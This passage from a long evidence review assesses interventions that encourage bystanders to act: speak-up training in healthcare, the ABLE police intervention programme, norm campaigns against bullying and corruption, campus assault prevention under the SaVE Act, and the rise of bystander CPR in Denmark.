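| Junior doctors and nurses in anaesthesia | Teamwork course with assertiveness, compared with a teamwork course alone | Speaking up, in both professions | Nurses still spoke up less than doctors |
| Newly qualified doctors | Lectures adapted from aviation, and discussion with senior doctors about their own early difficulties | Knowledge and attitudes | Behaviour |
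| Medical students in South Korea | Lectures, role-play and debriefing | Confidence about colleagues' errors | Confidence about senior doctors' errors |
| Nursing students in the US | An educational course | Confidence in speaking up | Perceived difficulty of speaking up to people with more authority |
| Nurses in Iran | Workshops on empowerment | Scores for safety culture and open communication | Frequency of reporting, and belief that errors go unpunished |

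The first study in the table, by Weiss and colleagues, is the closest match to Raemer's because it also used simulation in anaesthesia. It found an improvement, which probably came from the assertiveness training rather than from general encouragement to cooperate, because the comparison group also had teamwork training. The participants were junior doctors and nurses, who may have had more to learn than the qualified specialists in Raemer's Boston study.

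The study of newly qualified doctors was a poor test of whether the course changed behaviour, though its result looks like another failure. The researchers judged the doctors on how they broke bad news to patients and families. The course doesn't seem to have taught this skill, which has little in common with telling a consultant that he has misread a chart.

In both student studies, confidence rose but students still found it difficult to challenge superiors. Roh and colleagues, who ran the Korean study, attributed this to national customs under which people expect superiors to tell them what to do. But the American nursing students showed much the same pattern, so hierarchy at work can have this effect without those customs.

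Jones and colleagues found that most of the studies measured perceptions, or speaking up in simulations and classrooms, and very few measured speaking up in clinical work. Some reported improvements after training but had taken no measurements before it. Questionnaires can also mislead. In one study of a surgical checklist, staff answered that they had met no barriers to speaking up in the operating theatre, but in interviews they described intimidation and said that teams used the checklist only when surgeons supported it.

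Reviewers since 2020 have been unable to determine which parts of the training matter. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covered 14 healthcare studies, most of which relied on education. Kim, Appelbaum and colleagues (2020) argue in *Patient Safety Over Power Hierarchy* that training should cover the listener's skills as well as the speaker's. They found limited evidence about which components work and almost no studies of the emotional side of speaking up. Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* that whole teams train together on real clinical situations.

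Walther (2022) evaluated a programme that combined simulation with online learning. Afterwards, staff rated their assertiveness and speaking up above a benchmark, and their attitudes to safety had generally improved. Walther takes this as support for programmes that use several methods and continue over time, but these are again self-ratings.

The most favourable pooled result comes from training nurses to speak up about medical errors. Across nine studies with 804 participants, the effect on speaking-up behaviour was 0.58 (interval 0.14 to 1.03). Nurses spoke up on 38 per cent of occasions before training and 78 per cent after it. The comparison with untrained nurses is a better guide than this rise, because a nurse who meets the same kind of staged error twice will probably guess the second time what the exercise is about. Together with Weiss's study, this suggests that training can make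 nurses and junior staff speak up more, at least in exercises. The one good test with experienced doctors showed no gain, though it could have missed a moderate one.

### Police officers who intervene with colleagues

Police officers may have stronger reasons than anaesthetists to keep quiet about a colleague, since they depend on each other for protection. They also often have to act faster. In the mid-2010s the New Orleans police introduced Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC), a programme that taught officers to stop each other from committing misconduct. Its national successor is Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE). Georgetown University created ABLE with the New Orleans police, according to *ABLE Project provides tools for intervention and officer well-being* (2021), an article in The Municipal for American local officials.

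The Municipal cites the killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020 as a case in which nearby officers could have spoken up but did not. Body-camera transcripts filed in court, however, show that Thomas Lane, who had only just become a full officer, asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side. Derek Chauvin, a veteran of nearly two decades who was kneeling on Floyd's neck, refused, and Lane didn't insist. Lane had noticed the danger and knew what to suggest, but he stopped at the point the two-challenge rule covers, when a junior person has been refused and must decide whether to go further.

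Many forces instead teach officers that they have a legal duty to intervene. Georgetown Law's *General Questions* argues that such courses stress the duty without teaching officers how to carry it out. ABLE teaches tactics and the psychology of why witnesses hold back. Law360's *Growing Movement Teaches Cops To Confront Misconduct* gives an example in which an officer notices that a colleague's arrest report leaves out the force he used on a robbery suspect. The officer asks about it, but the colleague is adamant that he doesn't want the extra paperwork, and the officer has to decide what to do.

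ABLE also requires a police force to commit to Georgetown Law's *ABLE Program Standards* before using the curriculum. Georgetown Law's training module *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement* (2025) lists protecting those who intervene "from formal or informal consequences" among the programme's aims. The force's commitments include supporting intervention in policy, looking after officers' welfare, and adding no new requirements to report interventions, since an officer may be less willing to step in if he then has to inform on his colleague. But this last commitment also leaves researchers without an official count of interventions, so they can't tell from the files whether training has increased them.

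Georgetown University's *Workforce Development & Wellbeing* reports that more than 400 American agencies have adopted ABLE, but acknowledges little rigorous evidence of any effect beyond officers' own reported attitudes. In New Jersey, which has more than 31,000 officers, researchers surveyed officers immediately before and after compulsory training in ABLE and in a method for calming confrontations. The officers were highly receptive to both, but a survey on the day can't measure later behaviour. *Sergeant Coffee Needs You* (Pelfrey, 2024) evaluated a police bystander programme by asking how officers and their supervisors perceived it.

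Georgetown's own project is a cluster-randomised trial of ABLE that uses official data on officers' conduct, including use of force and complaints. No results seem to have appeared so far. Official records would be a better measure than those used in almost every other trial of bystander training, but a successful intervention can increase the amount of force they show. In the arrest-report example, if the officer succeeds, his colleague files the missing report and the records show one more use of force. A fall in recorded force would be good news for ABLE, but an unchanged figure could mean either that the training had no effect or that officers intervened more and reported force more honestly. Checking a sample of reports against body-camera footage would help to distinguish these possibilities.

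### Leaders' responses and fear of reprisal

Some studies gave several workplaces the same programme and found that it worked in only some of them. Comparing these workplaces can show what leaders contribute.

In one study that Jones and colleagues reviewed, researchers introduced meetings at 25 medical practices so that staff could raise problems safely. The meetings failed at seven practices. At each, a person in charge, usually the lead doctor or practice manager, refused to give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism, and the staff stopped trying. Where doctors took part and encouraged discussion, staff were more likely to say that speaking up had improved. The researchers explained the failures after they knew which practices had failed, so their explanation is less certain than a prediction would be.

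A larger project gave ten American hospitals workshops and online resources to improve their culture. The culture changed substantially at six of them. Staff at those six said they weren't afraid to speak up, while staff at the other four feared getting "in trouble for it". Patient death rates also fell more at the six hospitals that improved. This is one of very few findings that link speaking up to a reduction in actual harm, but a hospital that is good at changing its culture is probably also good at other things that keep patients alive.

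Some hospitals have executives visit the wards so that staff can tell them directly about problems. In one such programme, executives and staff resolved 96 per cent of the issues raised, and 73 per cent of the issues hadn't come up through incident reports or similar methods. Over six years the share of participants who said they now reported more incidents rose from 30 to 90.5 per cent, though the researchers had no figures from before the programme. Elsewhere executives promised action and didn't deliver, and staff became less willing to take part in later schemes. An employer that invites concerns and ignores them may therefore end up worse off than one that never invited them. One British study found that the visits had turned into a way of checking up on staff.

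A newsletter of the US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2013), describes a nurse who questioned an oncologist's chemotherapy order. When he rebuffed her, she asked the department head for advice, and the head told the oncologist to use the correct treatment. The oncologist then berated her. The head backed the nurse, and the oncologist received a reprimand, had to enter a performance improvement programme, and later apologised. Although a course could have taught the nurse to escalate, only the department head could show her colleagues that it was safe to do so.

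Hostility also makes it harder for people to see what is wrong. In a trial at three academic medical centres, researchers randomly assigned 76 junior anaesthetists to a normal or a rude environment in a simulated operation in which the patient had hidden bleeding. Raters who did not know which group each doctor was in judged that 91 per cent of those in the normal environment performed well enough overall, against 64 per cent in the rude one. The doctors in the rude environment also scored lower on vigilance, diagnosis and communication. In the five-step model, fear of other people's reactions mainly holds bystanders back at the end, once they have recognised the danger. This trial suggests that hostility can also interfere with the first step, noticing the problem.

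There is least evidence on protection from retaliation. One US medical school taught students and staff how they should treat each other and set up an anonymous system for reporting mistreatment. Afterwards, almost all students knew the reporting procedures, up from 67 per cent, and public humiliation, one of the most common complaints, declined considerably. The students still feared reprisals. A course elsewhere in the US required medical students to speak up about at least one situation during their hospital placements. All of them did, but 86 per cent found it difficult and 12 students reported negative reactions. Jones and colleagues criticise the organisers for saying too little about how they protected the students. A compulsory exercise can get everyone to speak up once, but the students face the consequences if it goes badly.

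Three features seem to separate successful programmes from the rest: practice, how leaders respond, and protection for people who intervene. Only practice has been tested in a randomised comparison, which involved 60 students. The evidence on leaders' responses comes from non-randomised comparisons between workplaces, and the evidence on protection comes mostly from what people say they fear. ABLE combines all three features, so even a clearly positive trial won't show which of them mattered. A police force could test the effect of protection by training all its officers and, in a randomly chosen half of its districts, strengthening protection for those who intervene.

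## Experiments that changed group norms or surroundings

Hospital staff spoke up more in workplaces where leaders welcomed it, so training bystanders may be the wrong place to start. Some psychologists think it is, and they try to change the pressure of the group rather than teach each person to resist it. One way is to change the social norm, meaning what members of a group believe the others do or approve of. Another is to change the setting, for example by posting a teacher in a corridor where harassment is common or by making reports easier to send.

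Elizabeth Levy Paluck, a Princeton psychologist who has run many of these experiments, argues in Behavioral Scientist's *A Fresh Approach to Understanding Sexual Assault* that bystander training assumes people know much more than they do. It is hard to tell in the moment whether someone is unhappy with what is happening, and anyone who speaks up may misread the scene or lose friends over it.

Paluck also doubts Burn's premise that a few repeat offenders commit most assaults, though she accepts that such offenders exist. If she is right, many offenders respond to their situation, and changing that situation could prevent assaults without anyone having to step in.

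Researchers measure a norm by asking people about others instead of themselves. They might ask pupils how many of their schoolmates spread rumours (the descriptive norm) and how many think it acceptable (the prescriptive norm). If most pupils dislike bullying but think the others enjoy it (pluralistic ignorance), correcting the mistake should make them more willing to object. But these norms are beliefs about other people, and the trials of student training showed that beliefs can improve without a matching change in behaviour.

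### Seed students in 56 schools

Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow tested the idea in New Jersey during the 2012–13 school year and published the results in 2016. A new state law required schools to provide anti-bullying programmes, and more than 110 middle schools applied to take part. The researchers selected 60, four of which dropped out before the draw. They then randomly assigned 28 of the remaining 56 schools to a programme called Roots. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2020), in *Changing Climates of Conflict*, describe how they chose the pupils:

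1. About three weeks into the school year, every pupil received a list of everyone at the school and named up to ten people they had chosen to spend time with recently. The answers from all 24,191 pupils gave the researchers a map of who attracted attention in each school.
2. In each Roots school, an algorithm selected 15 per cent of pupils, up to a limit of 64, with a balance of boys and girls and of year groups.
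3. The researchers drew half of these pupils at random and invited them to join. These "seeds" averaged 26 per school.
4. Pupils in the top 10 per cent of their school for the number of times others had named them counted as "social referents". Chance determined how many of them ended up among the seeds.

Green Dot's educators relied on school staff to help pick opinion leaders. In Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016), Paluck says that adults typically pick the "good" kids, but some of the pupils on her maps were "right smack in the center of student conflicts".

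A research assistant met the seeds every other week, and more than half of them attended regularly. The seeds listed the common kinds of conflict at their school, wrote slogans against them and put up posters showing the slogans beside their own photographs. Each seed also received 20 orange wristbands to give to pupils they saw calming a conflict or helping someone. According to CNN's *The key to stop bullying* (2016), the seeds gave out more than 2,500 wristbands, about one in six of those available. The researchers also taught the seeds how to handle conflicts, so about 7 per cent of pupils received some skills training, while the rest saw only the campaign.

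The main outcome was the number of conflicts in schools' disciplinary records, which 49 of the 56 schools supplied. The researchers estimated that Roots reduced the number from 2,695 to 2,012 among the 11,938 pupils in the programme schools, a fall of 25 per cent. The 2016 paper gave the fall as 30 per cent, and both Princeton and CNN repeated that figure. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2018) changed it to 25 per cent in *Correction*, explaining that they had divided a rounded figure adjusted for differences between schools by a rounded unadjusted one. They noted that the overall effect was still not statistically significant.

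The estimated fall is large enough to matter to a school, but the data are also compatible with no fall. Pupils can't improve disciplinary records by giving flattering answers, but the staff who write the records knew whether their school had the programme, and a campaign against conflict could have led them to record more incidents or fewer.

The programme also didn't clearly change the norms it targeted. At the end of the year, pupils in Roots schools and comparison schools gave similar answers about how common and how acceptable conflict was. Paluck suggested to CNN that the campaign had partly backfired, because pupils who saw it may have concluded that many of their schoolmates favoured bullying. But within Roots schools, pupils with a social referent among their seed friends thought more of their schoolmates disapproved of conflict.

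Pupils in Roots schools also talked more with friends about reducing conflict and wore more wristbands. These are weak evidence that pupils changed their minds, because the seeds gave the wristbands out and the seeds' friends could easily get one.

### Whether well-connected seeds mattered

Paluck and her co-authors reported that conflict fell further in schools where more of the seeds were social referents. The share of referents varied by chance, so the comparison is fair, but it involves at most 28 schools. AcaWiki's *Changing climates of conflict*, a volunteer-written summary, gives a fall of 60 per cent where referents made up a fifth of the seeds. That is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because the average Roots school had about five referents among its 26 seeds, already close to a fifth, and the average fall was 25 per cent.

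Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta (2023) reanalysed the data, which Paluck's team had made public, in *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions*. They examined how pupils' behaviour depended on whether they or their close friends were seeds. Having more friends among the seeds increased pupils' awareness of conflict, for example by making them more likely to wear a wristband. But neither that nor inviting a larger share of the referents significantly reduced the number of conflicts. Paluck's team had likewise found that contact with referents changed pupils' awareness and their view of the norm, but not how often they were in conflicts.

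The contrast between friends and whole schools could mean that Roots works through a school's general atmosphere, which all its pupils share, so a comparison of friends would miss the effect. But the overall fall in conflicts could also be chance, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations.

*Randomization Test for the Specification of Interference Structure* (2023) covers only wristbands and suggests that having at least one seed among one's friends makes the difference, however many there are. If that is right, a school with limited places would do better to spread them across friendship groups than to fill them from one popular circle.

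*Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) is the strongest challenge to using well-connected seeds. It examines an inexpensive way to find them without mapping friendships. Organisers pick pupils at random, ask each to name a friend, and invite the friend. Popular pupils are more likely to be named, so this method tends to reach them. The paper reanalyses the Roots data, giving more weight to schools whose seeds happened to resemble the groups this method would produce, and compares the weighted average with the unweighted one.

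The friend method did worse, with about 10 more conflicts per 100 pupils. For comparison, the average Roots school had about 15 per 100. The more cautious of the published tests gives *p* = 0.085, so the evidence is suggestive at most. It also depends heavily on one school, whose large weight supplied about two-thirds of the estimate for the friend method, which makes that estimate weak evidence about the other 27 schools.

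The result weakens the case for taking the trouble to find popular seeds, though it doesn't show that they do harm. The 2018 paper suggests that popularity might not help because the friends a pupil spends time with may not be the ones whose opinion counts, and because influential pupils may be harder to win over. Asking pupils whom they look up to might identify better seeds than asking whom they spend time with.

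### A film and a text message in Nigeria

In *Motivating the adoption of new community-minded behaviors* (2019), a study of 106 communities in the Niger Delta, Graeme Blair, Rebecca Littman and Paluck separated two possible reasons why people don't report wrongdoing: they may think nobody else does, or reporting may be too much trouble. Lack of concern was not the obstacle, since 83 per cent of people in a pilot survey there were angry about having to pay bribes. Yet earlier national campaigns had drawn at most 140 reports a year from a population of 174 million.

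The researchers set up a free number for reporting corruption by text and had a two-hour feature film made with well-known Nigerian actors. In half of the communities, they gave away a version with 17 extra minutes in which characters text reports to that number. The other communities got the film without these scenes, but a banner still advertised the number. A few weeks later, on a randomly chosen day, everyone in the community who used the main phone company was due to receive a text message explaining how to report, which they could do just by replying.

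| | Film scenes | Text message |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier it addressed | Belief that nobody else reports | Effort of reporting |
| Compared with | The same film without the scenes | Days before the message |
| Reach | About 15,900 copies | Sent to 683,000 people; perhaps a quarter received it |
| Extra reports of a specific corrupt act, per community | 0.007 a day (0 to 0.013) | 0.91 on the day it arrived (0.60 to 1.22) |

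Across all the communities, these figures amount to about 6 to 13 reports from the film scenes in the weeks before the text message, and about 96 from the message in a single day. The message had nearly all its effect at once. Counting every text about corruption or the campaign, it produced about five extra per community on the first day and 0.2 on the third day after. People who had seen the reporting scenes responded to the message no more than others did.

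The text message was the more effective campaign tool, but it also went to many more people. If a quarter of the phones received it, roughly one recipient in 1,800 sent a specific report that day, while the film scenes produced about one report for every 1,300 to 2,800 copies. Per person reached, the two may have been about equally effective. A mass text is far cheaper than a feature film.

The film scenes don't seem to have increased reports in the way the researchers intended. In a survey of 1,399 viewers, those who had seen characters send reports were no more likely to think reporting was common in their community (a difference of −0.003). But they did think that corruption was more widespread, that people were angrier about it, and that their community saw reporting as more dangerous. Blair and colleagues suggest that shared anger may have led to the extra reports.

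They also point out that people can't see others texting in reports. Only 5 per cent of those surveyed knew anyone who had sent one, so viewers had nothing around them to confirm what they had seen on screen. Pupils in New Jersey, by contrast, could see wristbands in the corridors. Most reports of wrongdoing stay confidential, so other witnesses have no evidence that anybody makes them.

Bickman and Green's shoplifting signs also told people how to report, but had no effect on whether witnesses did. One difference is that people can reply to a text message in a few seconds from wherever they are, while a shopper has to find a member of staff. Blair and colleagues could not check whether the reports were true, so their experiment doesn't show whether easier reporting also brings in more false alarms.

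Other attempts to reduce corruption with messages have often failed. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare* summarises a 2023 report by Peiffer and colleagues on nine experiments with 19 messages in seven countries. Most of the messages had no effect or backfired, and messages about the prevalence of corruption did harm. According to *The curse of good intentions*, a study in Lagos, only two earlier studies had tested whether messages change people's willingness to engage in corruption, and the messages in those studies did not persuade people to reject bribery.

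A laboratory study, *Who Doesn't?*, did get the intended effect. Participants who read a short note saying that corruption was rare made far fewer corrupt choices. A note saying that it was common made no difference, apparently because people already assumed it was. Telling people that a bad practice is rare may therefore work where they can believe it, but that is hard to believe in a country where most people see corruption every week.

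### Campus campaigns, reels and a pledge

Universities use posters and social media to spread the message that students look out for each other. Lee, Bouchard and Wong (2023), in *A Popular Approach, but Do They Work?*, found only 15 evaluations of such campaigns against sexual violence, covering eight campaigns and 38 outcomes. The results were mixed, but the campaigns showed promise for increasing knowledge, improving some attitudes and getting students to take part in prevention activities. Students who take part in an activity such as a march against assault may still not step in when they see someone at risk.

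In a more recent trial, Couto's *Sexual Assault Prevention via Bystander Intervention Using Instagram Reels* (2026) randomly assigned 157 students to watch one of four 20-second videos and questioned them straight afterwards. One video reported that more than 97 per cent of students believed their friends would check on a friend who seemed uncomfortable at a party. Another stressed that "Only 48%" of students had warned someone whose drink had been drugged. A third combined both kinds of message, and the fourth, the control, gave general advice on party safety.

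Students who saw the 97 per cent video rated the norm 0.43 points higher than the control group on a five-point scale, and their own intention to intervene 0.22 points higher. None of the videos changed attitudes, efficacy or willingness to take responsibility. The higher norm rating may mostly reflect recall, since the video had just told students how helpful others expected their friends to be.

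Students who saw the combined video also stated a stronger intention to intervene than the control group, by 0.22 points. But they rated the norm about 0.24 points lower than the control group did, a difference that could be due to chance. Since their intentions rose without a rise in the norm, it is doubtful that the norm strengthened intentions in either group.

The "48%" message also shows how a norm campaign can mislead. The figure appears to come from Couto's earlier survey, in which many of those who said no had probably never seen a drink being drugged. The video presented people who had no occasion to help as unhelpful, when a norm campaign should tell people that others are helpful.

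Couto emailed 2,000 students, and fewer than 8 per cent took part. The trial didn't record what participants did later. Couto suggests using the videos as reminders alongside training, but the trial didn't test the two together.

Students at one of Princeton's eating clubs, which host many of the university's parties, had begun making guests read a pledge about consent aloud at the door. In April 2016, Paluck, Ana Gantman and two graduate students tested this legalistic pledge against a version they had rewritten to appeal to morality, identity and norms. Door staff at two clubs randomly assigned guests to read one or the other and stamped their hands with a different mark for each pledge. As guests left, the researchers offered them free pizza for answering questions such as "Is consent confusing?"

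At the club that already had a pledge, guests who read the new version were more inclined to see consent as clear and assault as something that requires action. At the other club, the legalistic version did better. Novelty may have helped the new pledge at the first club, where members had heard the old one many times, but it can't explain the result at the second, where both versions were new. Every guest read a pledge, so the experiment can't show whether reading one is better than reading none. Gantman doesn't claim that the answers predict behaviour.

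Paluck concludes that colleges should fit their programmes to each group on campus. The two clubs belong to the same university and have similar members, so a text that works in one group may need testing again even in a similar group nearby. This is a serious practical drawback for any approach that depends on local norms, and it applies equally to companies with many teams.

### Changing the building

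Of the roughly 300 evaluations that Porat's team reviewed, only one altered the physical surroundings. Bruce Taylor and colleagues published that trial, called Shifting Boundaries, in 2013. It took place in 30 New York City middle schools and had two parts.

One part was six lessons on the law, gender roles and healthy relationships. The other was a set of changes around the school building. Pupils marked on maps where they felt unsafe, and the school put more teachers or security staff in those places. Staff also put up posters about harassment and dating violence, and could issue a "Respecting Boundaries Agreement", a school version of a restraining order that kept one pupil away from another. The researchers randomly assigned schools to the lessons, the building changes, both or neither.

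Six months later, pupils in schools with the building changes reported suffering less sexual violence, whether or not they had also had the lessons. The lessons alone had no such effect. Few studies directly compare teaching people with changing their surroundings, as this one did. Two of Porat's co-authors have called the building programme one of the most effective they looked at and a strong candidate for a larger trial.

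The evidence is still thin because each of the four groups had only seven or eight schools on average, and the results came from pupils' own answers. Reports of sexual harassment also rose on one measure and fell on another, which the researchers attributed to chance. Posters and agreements also tell pupils what the school disapproves of, so the building part was not purely a change of surroundings.

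Posting teachers at trouble spots fits the Jones Beach experiment, in which people who promised to watch a stranger's radio became more vigilant. A teacher assigned to a particular stairwell has accepted a similar duty, so it is clear whose job it is to act. Pupils reported where trouble happened but did not have to confront anyone.

Porat's team suggests testing other features of buildings. Students whose buildings have few common rooms tend to socialise in bedrooms, and an older study of fraternities found more sexual violence in houses with badly kept women's toilets. These are only associations, and a house that neglects its female guests probably differs in other ways.

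### Skills, norms and surroundings compared

Skills training has by far the most trials, and researchers have watched trained people act, though only in simulations. The gains are small, at around 0.3 standard deviations for students, and mostly cover the first few months. Norm campaigns have fewer trials but two of the strongest designs, because the New Jersey and Nigeria experiments used disciplinary records and text messages rather than self-reports. Neither campaign shifted the intended norm across the group. This is a more serious problem for the theory than a small effect would be, because the experiments were large enough to test it fairly.

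The evidence for changing surroundings looks better if we include experiments that nobody designed as programmes. A remark from another shopper, a request to watch a radio, a rude surgeon and a text message that needs only a reply all changed what people did, and researchers observed or had records of the behaviour. But most of these changes were brief, and the text message had lost most of its effect within three days. Shifting Boundaries is the only one of these studies in which an institution kept the change in place, and it measured the results with a questionnaire.

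Much of the case for changing norms and surroundings comes from one circle of researchers, since Paluck took part in the New Jersey, Nigerian and Princeton studies and in Porat's review. Similarly, much of the case for bystander training comes from the people who designed it. Paluck's team did publish the results that went against its theory, and it corrected its best-known figure downwards. None of these experiments compared a norm campaign with bystander training in the same population, so there is no good basis for replacing one with the other.

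## National records after training became compulsory

The experiments described so far took place in individual schools, universities or communities, which are too small to affect national statistics, but a law that makes training compulsory might affect them. US law has obliged colleges to offer bystander training since the mid-2010s, and Danish law has required courses in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) since 2005. CPR means pressing on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, usually with rescue breaths, to keep blood moving until an ambulance arrives. Reviving a person is very different from challenging a friend at a party, but Denmark has a national register that shows how often bystanders act, and the US has nothing comparable for assault.

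### The Campus SaVE Act

President Obama signed the Campus Sexual Violence Elimination Act, or SaVE Act, on 7 March 2013 as part of a larger law on violence against women. It applies to colleges that take part in federal student aid, and Lenoir Community College's *Campus SaVE Act* describes these as virtually every campus in the country. Colleges must publish more information about sexual violence, guarantee certain rights to victims, follow set standards in disciplinary cases and run prevention programmes. Gallaudet University's *Campus SaVE Act* lists consent, bystander intervention and risk reduction among the topics the teaching must cover.

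The Act leaves the choice of programme to each college, so a brief session may satisfy it, though brief sessions have a poor record. *What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?*, a summary of earlier reviews, describes a review of 84 single-session college programmes averaging 68 minutes. Only two had lasting effects on outcomes such as committing or suffering violence.

The duty is part of a statute, so an administration can't withdraw it as it could withdraw official guidance. As of October 2026, Congress does not appear to have repealed it. That doesn't show how strictly the Education Department enforces it.

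Kettrey and Thompson (2023) state in *Campus sexual assault prevention programs could do more to prevent violence* that only about half of colleges offer the required programmes. The study they link to, *Campus Sexual Violence Elimination Act* (Griffin and three co-authors, 2017), doesn't support that. In spring 2015 the researchers checked the websites of 435 colleges against 18 criteria drawn from the Act. Only 11 per cent met all of them, and the average college met ten. "About half" is therefore closer to the share of criteria the average college met than to the share of colleges with a programme.

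Many of the criteria concern definitions, statistics and procedures, so a college could run good training and still fail several. It could also describe online a programme that few students attend. The check was done in the Act's first full academic year, and compliance may have changed since. Colleges had little reason to fear enforcement at the time, because over twelve years complaints about more than 400 of them had led to only 62 audits.

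### A country without a count of assaults

Nobody knows whether sexual assaults on American campuses have fallen since 2013. Kettrey and Thompson point out that there is no national database with standardised measures, and colleges' own surveys define assault in different ways. In a 2019 survey of 33 campuses, one in five women said they had experienced some form of sexual assault since entering college.

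Colleges must publish the crimes reported to them, but those figures mostly reflect whether victims report. The American Association of University Women found that 91 per cent of colleges reported no rapes in 2014. Cantalupo, in *Institution-Specific Victimization Surveys*, concludes that federal law gives colleges inconsistent incentives to encourage reporting. A college that makes reporting easy will look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Yung found that reported sexual assaults rose by 44 per cent in the year a college was federally audited, compared with the years before, and then fell again, while reports of other crimes barely changed. A successful SaVE Act could therefore raise the official figures, at least at first. Cantalupo examines a possible remedy, requiring every college to survey its students roughly every five years.

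Trials of the programmes that colleges use are the nearest substitute for a national measure. *Effects of Campus Sexual Assault Prevention Programs on Attitudes and Behaviors* (Kettrey, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) combined 80 American studies from 1991 to 2021. It included every kind of campus prevention programme, whereas the Campbell review covered only bystander programmes. The programmes improved attitudes and knowledge more than they reduced violence. Trained students were slightly less likely to suffer an assault (a *g* of 0.15), but there was no significant effect on whether they committed one.

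An effect of 0.15 is small, though not trivial for so serious a harm. If 20 per cent of untrained students would suffer an assault, then by the usual conversion about 16 per cent of trained students would. Trained students could suffer fewer assaults even if they committed just as many, because many of the people who might assault them were not in the study.

The review doesn't show what the Act achieved, because it compares students who had a programme with students who didn't, and many of the studies predate the law. Kettrey and Thompson add that the programmes are no more or less effective than they were three decades ago. A law that spreads the programmes more widely can't be expected to achieve much more than they do.

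### Bystander CPR in Denmark

Denmark has kept a national register of cardiac arrests outside hospital since June 2001. Ambulance crews must fill in a form for every arrest in which they or a bystander attempt resuscitation, and the form records whether a bystander had started CPR. Researchers can use each patient's personal identity number to find out whether the patient survived.

*Association of National Initiatives to Improve Cardiac Arrest Management* (Wissenberg, Lippert and colleagues, 2013) covers 19,468 arrests that probably had a cardiac cause and were not witnessed by an ambulance crew. Bystanders gave CPR in 21.1 per cent of cases in 2001 and 44.9 per cent in 2010. The share of patients alive after 30 days rose from 3.5 to 10.8 per cent, according to the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in Denmark* (Jørgensen, 2015).

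*Training in Basic Life Support and Bystander-Performed Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Survival* (Jensen, Ersbøll and colleagues, 2023) continues the series to 2019. Its figures differ slightly from Wissenberg's because they include arrests with other causes. The table shows selected years.

| Year | Course certificates issued | Bystander CPR (%) | Alive after 30 days (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
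| 2005 | 35,000 | 27.0 | 4.5 | Courses became compulsory in schools |
| 2006 | 165,500 | 29.1 | 6.6 | Courses became compulsory for new drivers, from October |
| 2008 | 382,500 | 36.5 | 8.4 | Certificates reached their peak |
| 2010 | 255,000 | 43.6 | 8.8 | – |
| 2011 | 352,450 | 57.9 | 8.8 | A national protocol for telephone guidance began |
| 2015 | 249,250 | 70.0 | 9.3 | – |
| 2016 | 226,715 | 78.2 | 13.5 | The register moved to electronic records |
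| 2019 | 239,160 | 80.0 | 14.4 | A national app began alerting volunteers |

The rate has since fallen. Dansk Hjertestopregister's annual report, *Årsrapport 2023* (2024), gives 79.5 per cent for 2022 and 75.9 per cent for 2023, against a target of 85. The rate fell most in the Copenhagen region, and the register's steering group planned to check whether recording practice explained the fall. The 2023 rate is still well above the European average of 58 per cent that *Six years of spreading BLSD skills in schools* cites.

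The two Danish laws reached very different numbers of people. *Contemporary levels of cardiopulmonary resuscitation training in Denmark* (Grabmayr, Andelius and colleagues, 2022) reports that fewer than 30 per cent of pupils had completed the school training eight years after it became compulsory, while 55 per cent of adults under 30 named the driving-licence course as a source of their training. Learner drivers have to take the course to get a licence, whereas the school law relies on schools to organise lessons, much as the SaVE Act relies on colleges.

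Compulsory training was also not the main way adults learned CPR. In Grabmayr's survey of 2,085 people, 81 per cent had learned it at some point, most often at work. *Recruiting and Training Junior Medical Students as Basic Life Support Instructors* credits compulsory school programmes with contributing significantly to the doubling of bystander CPR up to 2010. This contribution is unlikely, because most pupils weren't getting the lessons.

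### Courses, telephone guidance and defibrillators

Denmark made several other changes around the same time as the courses. Jørgensen lists about 150,000 self-instruction kits handed out between 2005 and 2010, health professionals in emergency call centres from 2009, some 15,000 defibrillators outside hospitals by 2011, new hospital treatments and better-trained ambulance crews. The new treatments and better-trained crews could help patients survive but couldn't make bystanders start CPR.

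The courses could explain the slow rise in bystander CPR up to 2010, of about three percentage points a year, but they explain the 14-point jump in 2011 much less well. The number of certificates issued rose by about 97,000 that year, which is less than 2 per cent of the population, and an even larger increase in 2007 and 2008 had produced no such jump. The new telephone protocol is a better explanation, because a dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell even an untrained caller to start compressions and explain how.

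*Community Initiatives to Promote Basic Life Support Implementation* (Scapigliati, Zace and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier project in which 35,002 Danish pupils learned CPR and taught an average of 2.5 other people each. The national rate of bystander CPR did not improve significantly (the rates compared were 25.0 and 27.9 per cent). That is unsurprising, because the pupils and their families made up only about 2 per cent of the population, and few of them would have been present at a cardiac arrest in the following months. In a local Danish campaign that combined courses with about 50 television broadcasts, the rate rose from 47 to 70 per cent, but the comparison involved only 214 patients and survival didn't clearly change.

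Training and telephone guidance may also strengthen each other. Someone who has practised on a dummy can probably follow a dispatcher's instructions faster and press harder. But most people in Grabmayr's survey had last trained more than ten years earlier, though guidelines recommend a refresher every one or two years. Bystanders in the country surveyed still acted in about four out of five cardiac arrests, which suggests that guidance during the emergency matters a great deal.

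Defibrillators can't account for much of the rise in CPR. They would affect survival instead, though probably only to a limited extent, because bystanders gave a shock in only 1.4 per cent of arrests in 2001 and 8.7 per cent in 2020. In 2023 only about a sixth of patients had a heart rhythm that a shock can correct.

Part of the later rise may come from better records. According to *Traumatic cardiac arrest*, the register has used electronic records since 2016, with a manual check of each case. The number of recorded arrests rose by 40 per cent that year, while bystander CPR rose by eight points and survival by four. Behaviour is unlikely to have changed so much in a year. The jumps of 2011 and 2016 together make up over 40 per cent of the rise between 2005 and 2019.

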